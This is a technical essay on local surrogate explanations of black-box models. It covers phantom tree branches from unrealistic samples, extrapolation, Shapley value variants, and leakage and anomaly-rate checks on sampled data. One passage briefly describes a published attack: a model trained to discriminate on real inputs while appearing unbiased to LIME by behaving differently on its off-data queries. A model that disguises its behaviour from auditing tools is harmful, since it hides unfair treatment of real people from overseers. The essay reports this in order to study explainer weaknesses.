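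LORE's genetic search breaks correlations in the same way. A random replacement can turn a copy of (5,5) into (5,1), and a swap can turn (5,5) and (2,2) into (5,2) and (2,5). The fitness function doesn't correct this, because it rewards only the right label and closeness to the target. For the target (5,5), the black box outputs 0 at both the artificial point (3,5) and the real record (3,3), but the artificial point is closer in straight-line distance, so it would score higher.

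Rasouli and Yu argue that artificial samples should resemble the data used to train or test the black box, so EXPLAN starts by drawing from the training distribution. But its later steps can undo this resemblance. When EXPLAN moves samples closer to the target, it changes one feature at a time. If x2 contributed equally little at the sample (1,1) and the target (5,5), the sample would become (1,5). The interpolation in the balancing step is harmless for data on the diagonal, but when the data form separate clusters, it can put points in the empty space between them.

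Unrealistic samples can do harm because nothing in the black box's training guarantees that it treats them as it treats real records. The 30 grid points with no record can be labelled in 2³⁰ ways, about a billion, all compatible with perfect accuracy on the 12 records. The condition x2 ≥ 2 comes from one of these labellings. Another network trained on the same data could ignore x2 and still make the same predictions for every real applicant, and its surrogate would have no phantom leaf.

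Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same point in *Explaining any black box model using real data* with data that lie along two horizontal lines, at about x2 = −1 and x2 = +1. They draw two decision boundaries that separate the classes equally well on both lines but differ elsewhere. An explainer that samples uniformly around a point, including the empty space, can give x2 more importance than the data support. This happens to a point on the upper line under one boundary and to a point on the lower line under the other. The data give no reason to choose one boundary over the other, so the resulting explanation is arbitrary.

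The example involves slopes rather than branches, which shows that linear surrogates have a version of the problem. An ordinary least-squares fit to the 36 grid points gives x1 a coefficient of 0.214 and x2 a coefficient of 0.071. If the black box ignored x2, the second coefficient would be zero. A reader would conclude that x2 has a third of the influence of x1, but the only evidence that x2 has any separate influence would be three grid points where there are no records.

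The remaining cause lies in how a tree learner chooses its splits. C4.5, which both LORE and EXPLAN use, relies on entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If a share p of the samples in a branch has label 1, the entropy is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy equals 0 when all labels agree and 1 when they are evenly mixed. The gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the new branches, weighted by how many samples each receives. On the side of the grid where x1 ≥ 4, 15 of the 18 samples have label 1, so the entropy is 0.65. The split x2 ≥ 2 separates the labels completely, so it gains the full 0.65. The six real records on that side already have an entropy of 0, so no split could gain anything on them. C4.5 adjusts the gain for the number and size of the new branches, but neither the gain nor this adjustment distinguishes artificial samples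 from real records.

The usual protections against needless splits are weak here. Many tree learners require a minimum number of samples in each leaf, but an explainer can generate as many samples as needed. With 3,600 evenly spread samples instead of 36, the phantom leaf would hold 300. Pruning is meant to remove splits that fit noise, but the black box's labels contain none. For example, it always outputs 0 at (5,1). Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, who call trees a typical surrogate for LIME, point out that a surrogate needs enough capacity to capture the black box's local boundaries, but a tree with that capacity can also capture boundaries in empty regions.

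On the grid, the phantom leaf appears only when all of these conditions hold. It would disappear if the explainer sampled only along the diagonal, if the black box ignored x2, or if the learner required at least one real record in every leaf.

### Demonstrations with LORE and EXPLAN

Bobek and Nalepa ran LORE and EXPLAN on data they could plot and compared the original records with the samples each method generated. Both methods visibly changed the distribution. The trees fitted to the new distribution had several branches that contained no real records, and some of these branches produced counterfactuals in regions with no data. The extra branches also made the trees larger. They add that a domain expert may find such counterfactuals counterintuitive, because physical constraints can rule out combinations that the black box accepts.

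The plots show that the failure occurs in the published methods, and the measured shares from the synthetic data suggest that it isn't limited to a few chosen plots. Neither shows how often a user would notice it. LORE reports counterfactuals, so its phantom branches can reach the user directly. EXPLAN reports only the rule for the target, so a phantom branch can at most add an unnecessary condition to that rule.

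A tree can give a short rule for the target and still be wrong elsewhere. When Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on the German credit data, the trees were on average 4.3 levels deep, while the rule for the target had only 2.2 conditions. Much of each tree described regions outside the target's leaf, and LORE draws its counterfactuals from those regions.

Many of LORE's counterfactuals have a different defect, because the surrogate is wrong about the black box. Across three data sets and several black boxes, the two agreed on only 59% of the counterfactual instances that LORE built. The advice to lower x2 on the grid is right about the black box but leads to a point without records. A counterfactual can have either defect without the other, so submitting it to the black box can expose a wrong prediction but not a phantom.

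The number of phantom branches in a surrogate depends heavily on how it samples. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compared six explainers on the same target and the same neural network, which was trained on two interlocking crescents of points. The six neighbourhoods looked very different. LIME sampled from a bell curve around the target, and another method filled a ball around the nearest point that received a different prediction. PALEX replaced random subsets of the target's values with values from the data, then weighted each sample by how often it and the target appeared together in frequent patterns of the training set. This weighting could reduce the influence of combinations like (5,1), whereas LORE does not weight its samples.

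### Rules can be too complicated for other reasons

A tree can produce needlessly long rules without having phantom branches. Bobek and Nalepa criticize LORE and EXPLAN for several other sources of complexity, which would remain even if every artificial sample were realistic.

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes, and it can approximate a slanted line only with a series of steps. In one demonstration, the black box had a straight, slanted boundary, and LORE, EXPLAN and Anchor all approximated it with more complicated shapes.

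A tree needs many leaves to reproduce a diagonal boundary on the grid as a staircase. Suppose the black box outputs 1 when x1 + x2 ≥ 7. The six points (1,6), (2,5), (3,4), (4,3), (5,2) and (6,1) all receive a 1, but any rectangle that contains two of them also contains a point that receives a 0, so each needs its own leaf. The five points from (1,5) to (5,1) along the other side of the boundary receive a 0 and need separate leaves for the same reason. A tree that matches the black box at every grid point therefore needs at least 11 leaves. On a grid with n values per feature, it needs at least 2n − 1, whereas a single linear inequality describes the same boundary.

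If real records filled all 36 points, the tree would still need its 11 leaves, and none of them would be phantom. When records lie only on the diagonal, the tree has phantom branches and is also more complicated than it needs to be. The records occupy six positions, so at least five of the 11 leaves must be empty, and the single split x1 ≥ 4 would again be right for every record.

A curved boundary looks straighter in a smaller neighbourhood, but a slanted one doesn't become parallel to an axis. If the boundary runs from corner to corner of a square and the samples fill the square evenly, the best split on a single feature classifies 75% of them correctly, whatever the size of the square. Further single-feature splits approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. LUX, the method that Bobek and Nalepa propose, avoids this by allowing splits on a combination of two features.

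**Distant clusters.** In another demonstration, the data form several clusters and the target lies near the boundary between two of them. That boundary would be enough to explain the prediction locally. But according to Bobek and Nalepa, LORE and EXPLAN will always include other, possibly distant clusters in the neighbourhood, so the tree needs extra branches to separate them. Those branches contain real records but have little to do with the target.

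For EXPLAN, this follows from its minimum of 250 samples per class, however far away the samples are. With four classes, half of the balanced set would belong to the two classes that play no part in the nearest boundary. The claim is less obvious for LORE, because its designers described it for two-way decisions and its fitness function rewards closeness. In Rasouli and Yu's own measurements, the average distance between the neighbourhood and the target was almost three times as large for EXPLAN as for LORE.

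Rasouli and Yu argue that a neighbourhood with very small distances describes only a "hyper-local" piece of the boundary, and that a method needs diverse samples to capture how the black box behaves. They therefore don't regard a greater distance as a fault in itself. By their measure of diversity, LORE tends to vary only a few features, while EXPLAN varies many. Both positions are reasonable, because a tree that describes several clusters may help someone debugging a model, even though it gives too much detail to a clerk who wants to know about one refusal.

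Explanations also vary by chance. Bobek and Nalepa requested five explanations of the same instance on the same data and got different answers. They then measured this variation on synthetic data with the Jaccard index, which here measures the overlap between the features that two rules use. With 4 features, the index was 0.84 for LORE and 0.76 for EXPLAN. With 49 features, it was 0.40 and 0.15. For comparison, two rules that use three features each and share one score 0.20.

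Rasouli and Yu had obtained much better results on real data. Over five runs, EXPLAN's index lay between 0.70 and 0.89, and LORE's between 0.69 and 0.86. Some of the best scores came from their version of the Compas data, which had 52 features, so a large number of features can't be the whole explanation. The synthetic data probably also made the task harder because it gave the learner many splits of nearly equal value. In one of the synthetic data sets with 49 features, 22 carry information about the label and another 11 are redundant, so the split the learner picks depends on a few random samples.

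Phantom branches and chance splits respond differently to a larger sample. Suppose the explainer draws n points at random from the original grid. The probability that none of them falls on the three points of the phantom leaf is (11/12)ⁿ. With 20 draws, the phantom leaf would be missing from about 18% of runs, and with 200 it would almost never be missing. A larger sample therefore makes the explanation more stable but also makes the phantom leaf more likely to appear, so a rule that is the same in every run may still have a condition that no real record needs.

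Published comparisons differ on which method gives the longest rules. Rasouli and Yu counted an average of 3.08 conditions per rule for EXPLAN, 2.35 for Anchor and 1.78 for LORE. Bobek and Nalepa ranked the methods by simplicity on 57 data sets and placed LORE last, behind EXPLAN and Anchor. Their measure was the number of distinct features rather than conditions, and Rasouli and Yu used only three data sets. Neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

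### Complexity, fidelity and the size of the region

Some of a surrogate's complexity comes from having to describe a large region. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, analyse how a surrogate's complexity relates to its fidelity and its "coverage". Coverage here means the size of the region the surrogate is supposed to describe, rather than the share of real records that satisfy a rule.

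In their introductory example, a tree with seven leaves imitated a black box with 92% accuracy over the whole range of the data. If the surrogate has to describe only a well-chosen part of that range, a tree of the same size can do at least as well, or a smaller tree can reach the same accuracy. Local surrogates therefore give up generality for a better combination of simplicity and fidelity. Guidotti and colleagues similarly found that LORE's local trees had average depths between 4.2 and 5.0 on three data sets, compared with 6 to 12 for single trees fitted to all the test records. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of region size, because the local trees learned from artificial samples and the global ones from real records.

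The experiments in *Understanding surrogate explanations* drew 2,000 points uniformly from a ball around the target and repeated this for a range of radii. In one experiment, the black box was a neural network trained on two concentric circles of points, and the surrogates were trees. With no limit on their size, the trees had good fidelity at every radius and became simpler as the radius shrank. Further runs limited the trees' depth to four levels and then to one.

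As the radius shrank, the linear surrogate on the two crescents improved in fidelity, and its coefficient for the first feature changed from positive to negative. Repeated fits on fresh samples of 200 points showed the same general trend, with lower accuracy and slightly more variation at larger radii.

Poyiadzi and colleagues say that a very small region with a simple and accurate surrogate would probably not be much use. Between two surrogates of equal complexity and fidelity, they prefer the one that describes the larger region. They recommend that users look at a range of radii instead of relying on a single fixed one.

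This account explains why a wide neighbourhood leads to a complicated tree, but it can't be used to detect a phantom branch. The ball is a region of the input space, so its radius doesn't indicate how many real records it contains. The fidelity score is also calculated from artificial points. On the original grid, a tree with one split has a fidelity of 92%, and a tree with two splits has 100%. By these measures, the second split seems reasonable because it adds only a little complexity and raises fidelity by eight percentage points. But both trees score 100% on the real records, so the second split doesn't improve fidelity there.

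Limiting the tree to one split would remove the phantom leaf from the grid, but only because the learner makes the phantom split last. The learner orders splits by how well they separate the labels of the artificial samples. If the black box's predictions varied more in the empty regions than among the real records, the same limit could keep a phantom split and drop the one needed to fit the real records.

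## Is a phantom boundary false, or true of the model where no data lie?

In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa call counterfactuals from phantom branches "false". That word is hard to justify for the 6×6 grid, where the phantom leaf agrees with the black box. Whether and how a phantom boundary is flawed depends on what the black box does in that region and on whether inputs there could exist.

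On the grid, the black box changes its output at a place where a record could exist but none does, so the boundary describes the black box correctly.

A surrogate can also draw a boundary where the black box doesn't change its output. If the samples with x1 ≥ 4 include x2 = 1 and x2 = 3 but not x2 = 2, any threshold between 1 and 3 fits them equally well. The tree may then predict 0 at (5,2), where the black box outputs 1. This is a mistake that can be found by submitting (5,2) to the black box.

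Other boundaries involve inputs that can't exist. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, give the example of telling a rejected borrower to earn a negative income. Querying the black box doesn't expose this fault, because recognizing it requires knowing what an income is.

A lack of records doesn't show that an input is impossible. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* separates physical limits from the rules for selecting data and the conventions for recording it. A negative age breaks a physical limit. An age of 15 breaks only the selection rule of the Adult census data, which covers people over 16, and an age of 30.5 breaks only the convention of recording age in whole years.

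### The case against: extrapolation

Bobek and Nalepa designed LUX for domain experts, who they say mostly want to know which patterns in the data the model uses. A lending expert who reads "if x1 ≥ 4 and x2 ≥ 2, then grant" will probably assume the model learned the second condition from past applicants, even though the model couldn't have learned it from them. That misreading is plausible but untested. The LUX user study compared textual and visual versions of LUX's own explanations, with 19 participants who had basic knowledge of data science, so it doesn't show how experts read phantom branches.

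The other part of the case concerns the black box. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticised permutation importance, which measures how much a feature matters by shuffling its column and recording how much the model's accuracy drops. Shuffling breaks the link between related features. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, the shuffled table will contain pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the model has to extrapolate to them. The version published in 2021, with Zhou as an additional author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

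One of Hooker and Mentch's demonstrations closely resembles the grid. The outcome depends on x1 alone, plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, has no effect on the outcome, but its correlation with x1 is 0.9, so the 200 training points lie along the diagonal of a square. Hooker and Mentch averaged 100 random forests trained on such data. The averaged output depended roughly on x1 alone among the points, as it should, but it also changed with x2 in the empty corners.

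The shape of a tree's leaves causes the error. Each leaf is a rectangle that predicts the average outcome of the training points inside it. A leaf that covers the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low has to extend as far as the diagonal to contain any points. If it extends upwards, it contains points with a high x1 and correctly predicts a high outcome. If it extends sideways, it contains points where both features are low and predicts a low outcome. The forest averages over both kinds of tree, so its output in the corner is too low.

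An explainer that sampled this corner would correctly find that the forest's output depends on x2 there. But the dependence comes from the rectangular regions into which the trees divide the input space, and the process that generated the data has no such dependence.

Neural networks had a different problem. Across 100 networks, the outputs varied much more in the empty corners than near the data, so a boundary there depends largely on which network someone trained. Freiesleben and König (2023) state more generally in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that models disagree where they have to extrapolate, even if they were fitted to the same data and perform equally well on a test set.

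These effects can distort an explanation considerably. In a simulation with ten features and 2,000 observations, two features had a correlation of 0.9. When the model was a random forest or a neural network, permutation importance ranked both above three other features with the same true effect. This did not happen with a linear regression. Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation importance misleads when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, and that neither condition is enough alone.

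They exempt LIME from the criticism because they think it stays close to the data, although they suspect that counterfactual methods may have the same problem. The exemption doesn't fit LIME's version for tables, which draws each feature separately and so puts samples in the empty corners of the feature space, much as shuffling does.

Recent papers have repeated and extended the argument. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, apply it to SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Their examples of impossible data include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

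Sarpong and Commey also describe an attack that exploits the gap. Slack and colleagues showed how to train a model that discriminates on real data but looks unbiased in LIME's explanations, because it behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs LIME tests it on. The off-data answers correctly reflect the model's behaviour on those inputs, but they hide how it treats real people.

### The case for: debugging, audits and new populations

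A boundary in a region without data can still be true of the model. The forest's output changes with x2 in the empty corner, and some people need to know that. Bobek and Nalepa concede that such explanations could be valuable for debugging a model.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) explains the difference by comparing an auditor with a scientist. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, and these checks can cover its behaviour for unrealistic combinations of features. The scientist wants to learn about the world from the model, and so is interested only in the model's properties that correspond to something in the world.

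An audit for discrimination may even require inputs that no record resembles. If the law forbids a bank to use x2, a black box that outputs 1 when x1 ≥ 4 is lawful and one that outputs 1 when x2 ≥ 4 is not. The two agree on all 12 records of the diagonal data on the grid, so an explainer confined to the diagonal could never distinguish them. An explainer that also queried (5,1) could, because the first model outputs 1 there and the second outputs 0.

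In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger defends using hypothetical inputs deliberately, for instance to test robustness, as long as the study states that goal. An explanation of behaviour among plausible records shouldn't rely on an undisclosed, different population. Burger adds that the presence of rare or impossible samples does not prove a surrogate inaccurate.

Even impossible inputs are useful in a robustness test. A typing error or a numerical code for missing values can put a negative age into a bank's system, and the bank may want to know what the model will do with it.

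### A new record at (5,1)

Suppose a new applicant arrives at (5,1) after the explainer has run. The tree with the single split x1 ≥ 4 predicts that the black box will output 1, but the black box outputs 0, as the phantom leaf predicted. Deleting that leaf because no record had reached it would have removed the correct prediction.

This matters most when the population is changing. If the bank expands into a region where many applicants resemble this one, the phantom leaf describes how the model will treat them.

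However, the forecast covers only the black box's output, not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, and none of the 12 records provides evidence about that. If the applicant borrows elsewhere and repays, and the bank adds the case to its training data, training would push the next version of the model toward outputting 1 at (5,1). The phantom boundary may then disappear, while the boundary at x1 = 4 would probably remain because it has records on both sides.

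Both sides are therefore right about this applicant, because the phantom leaf described the model accurately and no data supported the model's prediction. An explanation could convey both facts by keeping the branch and stating that no real record reaches it.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, named this choice in a dispute about Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Calculating it requires a rule for filling in the features that are still unknown. The *interventional* version fills them in without regard to the known ones, which produces combinations where no data lie. The *observational* version uses only values that occur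 together with the known ones.

A black box that outputs x1 shows the difference. At the record (5,5) its output is 5, and its average over the 12 diagonal records is 3.5, so the attributions must sum to 1.5. The interventional version assigns all 1.5 to x1. In the observational version, learning that x2 = 5 reveals that x1 = 5, so whichever feature is learned first gets the full 1.5. Each feature therefore gets 0.75 when averaged over the two orders, even though the black box doesn't use x2.

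The same thing happened with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model without body mass index on health-survey records to predict death within five years. The observational version still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features the model does use.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. In the first of two supporting experiments, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set the features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so they recommend being true to the model when an applicant asks what to change. The test was bound to favour that version somewhat, because it measured success by the model's own output, and replacing features one at a time can create unrealistic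 applicants.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model and tried to recover those genes from its explanations. Here the observational ranking found more of them, because it spreads credit among correlated genes, while Lasso tends to pick one and drop the others. A biologist looking for genes to test cares about the disease, which many different models could describe equally well.

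Surrogate trees have branches and Shapley values don't, but the choice between explaining the model and explaining the data is the same for both. The condition x2 ≥ 2 belongs in an explanation of how the bank's model decides, but not in an account of which applicants repay their loans.

Only someone who can query the model has this choice. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from the data and the model's predictions alone, so its explanations can only be true to the data. For the same reason, it couldn't distinguish the lawful model from the unlawful one in the example above.

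### What "Faithful to What?" adds

Even on real records, an explanation can be true to the model without being true to the data. Eshbaugh (2025) tested this in *Faithful to What?* (listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference), using linear surrogates that describe a neural network over a whole data set instead of around one target. The distinction also applies to local surrogates.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, the network explained 87% of the variation in real costs, and a linear regression trained directly on the data explained 78%. The linear surrogate matched the network's outputs closely, with a fidelity (R²) of 0.92, but explained only 67% of the variation in real costs.

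Part of this result follows from the definitions. A linear surrogate cannot predict costs better than the best linear formula on the same data, so it always misses whatever makes the network better than linear regression, however high its fidelity.

The drop from 78% to 67% is harder to explain. If both linear formulas were the best possible fits on the data used for scoring, those 11 points would be the part of the network's error that a linear formula can predict. The network's total error is only 13 points, so a simple linear correction would raise its score from 87% to 98%. Training would normally have removed an error that easy to correct, so the surrogate probably wasn't the best linear fit on those data.

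Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices is closer to the question of phantom boundaries, because it includes inputs from outside the training range. The network learned only from homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. The errors below are root mean squared errors against real prices:

| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
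| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The highest-income group contains many cases like the new applicant at (5,1). The surrogate imitated the network as well there as in the middle group, while the network's error rose by almost 80%. For the lowest incomes, fidelity fell by more than half, but the network remained almost as accurate as before. The fidelity score therefore did not show where the network's answers could be trusted.

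### What remains once the inputs are stated

Much of the dispute disappears when an explainer states which inputs an explanation is about. Freiesleben and König say that people who are confused about how to sample are often confused about what they want to explain. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) accepts both the model and the structures in its input data as legitimate things to explain. A boundary that correctly describes the model in a region without data is useful in a stress test but misleading in a description of how the model treats applicants like those on file. A boundary that misrepresents the model is an error in either case.

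Leaving the inputs unstated can hide an explanation's errors. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that if an explanation is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is always another on which its largest error is at least as great as that of the best simple model over the whole input space. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood by sampling along the straight line from the target to the input where the explanation is most wrong. On the grid, the split x1 ≥ 4 is right for every record, but the line from (5,5) to (5,1) ends at an input where the split is wrong. The theorem does not require the second neighbourhood to contain realistic inputs, so the error may be irrelevant to the reader. Readers can judge whether it is only if the explanation's purpose is stated.

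Stating the inputs is harder for counterfactuals, because a refused applicant wants to know what the model would do with a changed application, which is usually not on file. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues supports being true to the model here, but only inputs that the applicant could reach are useful. Freiesleben and König point out that even this restriction depends on the purpose. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's age is useless as advice on how to succeed, but it may be good grounds for contesting the refusal.

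It is also unclear where the data end. If all 20 features in the German credit data were divided into four ranges each, almost every new applicant would have a combination that no earlier record had. A bank can't treat all these applicants as outside the data, since the model is meant to generalise to them. Freiesleben and König want explanations to describe a model where it is "at least putatively" qualified, but that requires a measure of how close an input must be to real records, and the purpose of the explanation doesn't determine that measure.

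## How can one check whether the artificial samples resemble real data?

Before fitting a surrogate, one can use several checks to compare the artificial samples with real data. Some samples are impossible, like an applicant with a negative income, and break a rule that someone can write down. Others are merely unusual, like a 19-year-old who earns more than the bank's director, and can be detected only by comparison with real records. These two faults need separate checks because, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* notes, a generator can preserve the correlations in the data and still produce impossible inputs, or satisfy every rule and still produce odd combinations.

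### Probability leakage

*Probability leakage* is the share of artificial samples that break stated constraints. The term comes from *On Probability Leakage* (Briggs, 2012), where it describes statistical models that give some probability to outcomes the evidence rules out. In one example, a regression predicts how many callers give up waiting at a company's two help lines. It passed the usual diagnostic tests, but for typical inputs it gave a 38% chance of a negative number of callers at one location and about 2% at the other.

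Burger applies the idea to the generators that explainers use. If Q is the distribution of the artificial samples and C is the set of inputs that satisfy the constraints, the leakage is

L = Q(X ∉ C)

To estimate it, one counts the samples outside C and divides by the number of samples.

The result depends on which constraints go into C. Briggs describes a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree. A continuous bell curve gives zero probability to the exact readings the device can show, so its leakage is 100%, however well it fits the temperatures. The same would happen with a bell curve for age in whole years, so Burger counts fractional values separately. In one test of LIME's sampler, 99.93% of the samples had a fractional age or number of working hours. The remaining one in 1,500 was presumably the target instance itself, which LIME puts first in every neighbourhood.

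Some constraints involve several features at once. Björklund and colleagues give an example from particle physics, where an artificial record of a collision could violate the conservation of energy even if each value in it is possible on its own. Only someone who knows the subject can supply such a rule, and without it the measured leakage will be too low.

Leakage can be high even when all the samples lie very close to the target. Suppose that two features can't be negative, that both are zero at the target, and that the generator adds independent noise that is symmetric around zero. Each feature then becomes negative with probability 1/2. The probability that neither does is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so

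L = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

The leakage doesn't depend on the size of the noise, so it stays at 75% in a smaller neighbourhood. With k such features, the leakage is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is 97% for five.

Preserving the correlation between the features doesn't solve the problem. For normally distributed noise with correlation ρ, the probability that both features stay non-negative is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the leakage only from 75% to 67%, and a negative correlation raises it.

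Burger's second experiment measured leakage on census records from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a table of 48,842 people. It used five numerical features: age, level of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. Age, gain and loss had to be non-negative, and the hours had to lie between 0 and 168. Three generators each produced 5,000 samples for each of 250 targets:

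| Generator | Samples that break a physical constraint |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | 72.9% |
| Gaussian noise with the covariances of the training data | 73.2% |
| Resampling from the 150 nearest training records | 0% |

Both Gaussian rates are close to 75% because most people in the table have neither a capital gain nor a capital loss. They are slightly below 75% because some targets have one. If a target's gain is one standard deviation above zero, the noise makes it negative in only 16% of samples, and the leakage for that target falls to 58%. A correlation of about −0.02 between gains and losses would explain the small difference between the two rates. Resampling could not have produced any violations because it only returns copies of real records.

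In the next experiment, LIME's own sampler broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of samples. This figure is weak evidence about LIME in general, because the six features used didn't include capital gain or capital loss, and only two, age and weekly hours, were numerical. According to LIME's documentation, the sampler by default draws each numerical feature from a bell curve centred on its average in the training data, not on its value for the target. The average age in the Adult data is almost three standard deviations above zero, so the sampler rarely produces negative ages.

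A feature that is zero for most people would give a very different result. If 95% of records have a zero and the other 5% share one positive value, the average is only 0.23 standard deviations above zero. About 41% of draws from a bell curve with this average and spread fall below zero, and two such features would together produce a leakage of about 65%. But these figures apply only when LIME's binning is switched off, as in Burger's experiment. With the default bins, the sampler keeps each draw within the edges of its bin, which should prevent negative capital gains.

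Burger also found that 4.5% of LIME's samples broke the Adult data's selection rules for age and working hours, and that about 5.3% lay outside the range of the training records. Failing either check does not count as leakage, because a real person could fail it too.

### Anomaly rates

An anomaly rate measures how many samples are unusual. In Burger's third experiment, the calculation had four steps:

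1. Set aside real records that played no part in training the black box or generating the samples, and divide them into a reference half and a calibration half.
2. For each calibration record, measure the distance to its 15 nearest neighbours in the reference half.
3. Set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these distances, so that 10% of the calibration records exceed it.
4. Measure the artificial samples in the same way. The anomaly rate is the share of them that exceed the threshold.

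Real people can be unusual too, and this threshold is designed to flag about 10% of real records. An anomaly rate of 12% among the artificial samples would therefore be unremarkable, while a rate of 36% would suggest that many of them are unlike the real records. To judge this, readers need to see the rate for real records alongside the rate for the samples. The rate for real records should be measured on records that were not used to set the threshold.

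That rate won't be exactly 10%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that thresholds of this kind are correct only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. The true share of real records above the threshold typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration records, and by about 0.4 points with 5,000. Burger had several thousand calibration records and measured a rate of 10.1% on independent real records.

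A yes-or-no threshold also discards information about how unusual a sample is. Bates and colleagues keep it by giving each sample a p-value, which is

p = (1 + number of calibration records at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration records. If n is 99 and a sample is more unusual than all of them, its p-value is 0.01.

Even a precise measurement of artificial samples can be hard to interpret without the same measurement for real records. In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) measured the average distance from an artificial sample to the nearest real record. For data on forged banknotes, it was 0.188 for LIME and 0.193 for D-LIME, a variant that groups existing records instead of perturbing the target. They did not include held-out banknotes as a baseline, so a distance of 0.19 could mean that the samples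 are unrealistic, or it could be the normal spacing between banknotes.

A single distance threshold is also unfair to groups whose records are far apart. Suppose the incomes of a bank's wealthy applicants typically differ by 50,000, and those of applicants who work as clerks by 500. A sample with an income 40,000 from the nearest real one would be ordinary among the wealthy applicants but very strange among the clerks.

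The *local outlier factor* corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. *ElliCE* (2026) uses it to judge whether counterfactuals are plausible. A value above 1 means that the counterfactual lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Laugel and colleagues had earlier proposed a simple version that uses only one neighbour. It finds the nearest real record that the black box correctly places in the same class as the counterfactual, then divides the distance between the two by the record's distance to its own nearest neighbour in that class. In the example, the ratio would be 0.8 among the wealthy applicants and 80 among the clerks.

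### How correlated features affect the rate

Burger first tested anomaly checks on two artificial features with a correlation of 0.95. The exact density was known, so the check could flag every sample whose density was below the 10th percentile of a separate reference set. It flagged 9.8% of held-out reference points. The rates for artificial samples depended on the size of the noise and on whether the noise had the same correlation as the data:

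| Size of the noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

Measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours gave a similar result with a nearest-neighbour threshold. The average radius and perimeter of the nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. At a noise size of 0.35, 66.4% of the samples made with independent noise were unusual, compared with 11.7% of those made with correlated noise. Independent noise can increase a nucleus's radius while reducing its perimeter, which would require a very odd shape. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of only about 0.31, the rates were nearly equal, at 7.5% and 7.3%.

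Reducing the noise lowers the anomaly rate but has no effect on the 75% leakage calculated above. The anomaly rate measures only whether the samples lie near real records, not whether they cover the variety of those records, so a rate far below 10% doesn't mean that the samples are more realistic than real data. A generator that returned 5,000 copies of a typical target would have an anomaly rate of zero.

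### Do less realistic samples change the explanation?

In the third experiment, Burger trained a random forest on the six Adult features and explained its predictions for 250 targets. For each target, several samplers each produced a neighbourhood of 1,500 samples, and Burger fitted a surrogate to each one with LIME's weighted ridge regression. Joint resampling drew complete records from the 150 training records nearest to the target. The shuffled versions permuted the columns of that neighbourhood separately, which kept the values of each feature but broke the links between features. The last sampler was LIME's own.

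The table compares each surrogate with the one from joint resampling. The coefficient distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of six coefficients.

| Sampler | Anomaly rate | Coefficient distance | Different top-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resampling | 4.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Joint resampling, second draw | 4.2% | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 4.4% | 0.052 | 16.4% |
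| Categorical columns shuffled | 4.8% | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 4.8% | 0.060 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 35.9% | 0.247 | 90.0% |

The second draw, from the same sampler, changed the top-ranked feature for 8% of the targets by chance alone. Shuffling all the columns raised this to 20%, so the links between features affect the explanation.

The anomaly check barely detected the shuffling. All the shuffled neighbourhoods had anomaly rates below the 10.1% for independent real records, probably because the 150 nearest records already resemble each other, so most recombinations of their values are close to some real record. An anomaly rate below that of real records therefore does not guarantee that the sampler has preserved the relationships in the data.

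Less realistic samples didn't necessarily make the surrogate less faithful. Burger compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 nearest held-out records. The average squared disagreement was between 0.0064 and 0.0066 for all the local samplers, shuffled or not, and 0.0172 for LIME's own sampler. On the target itself, the shuffled samples gave a smaller average error than complete records, about 0.034 compared with 0.043.

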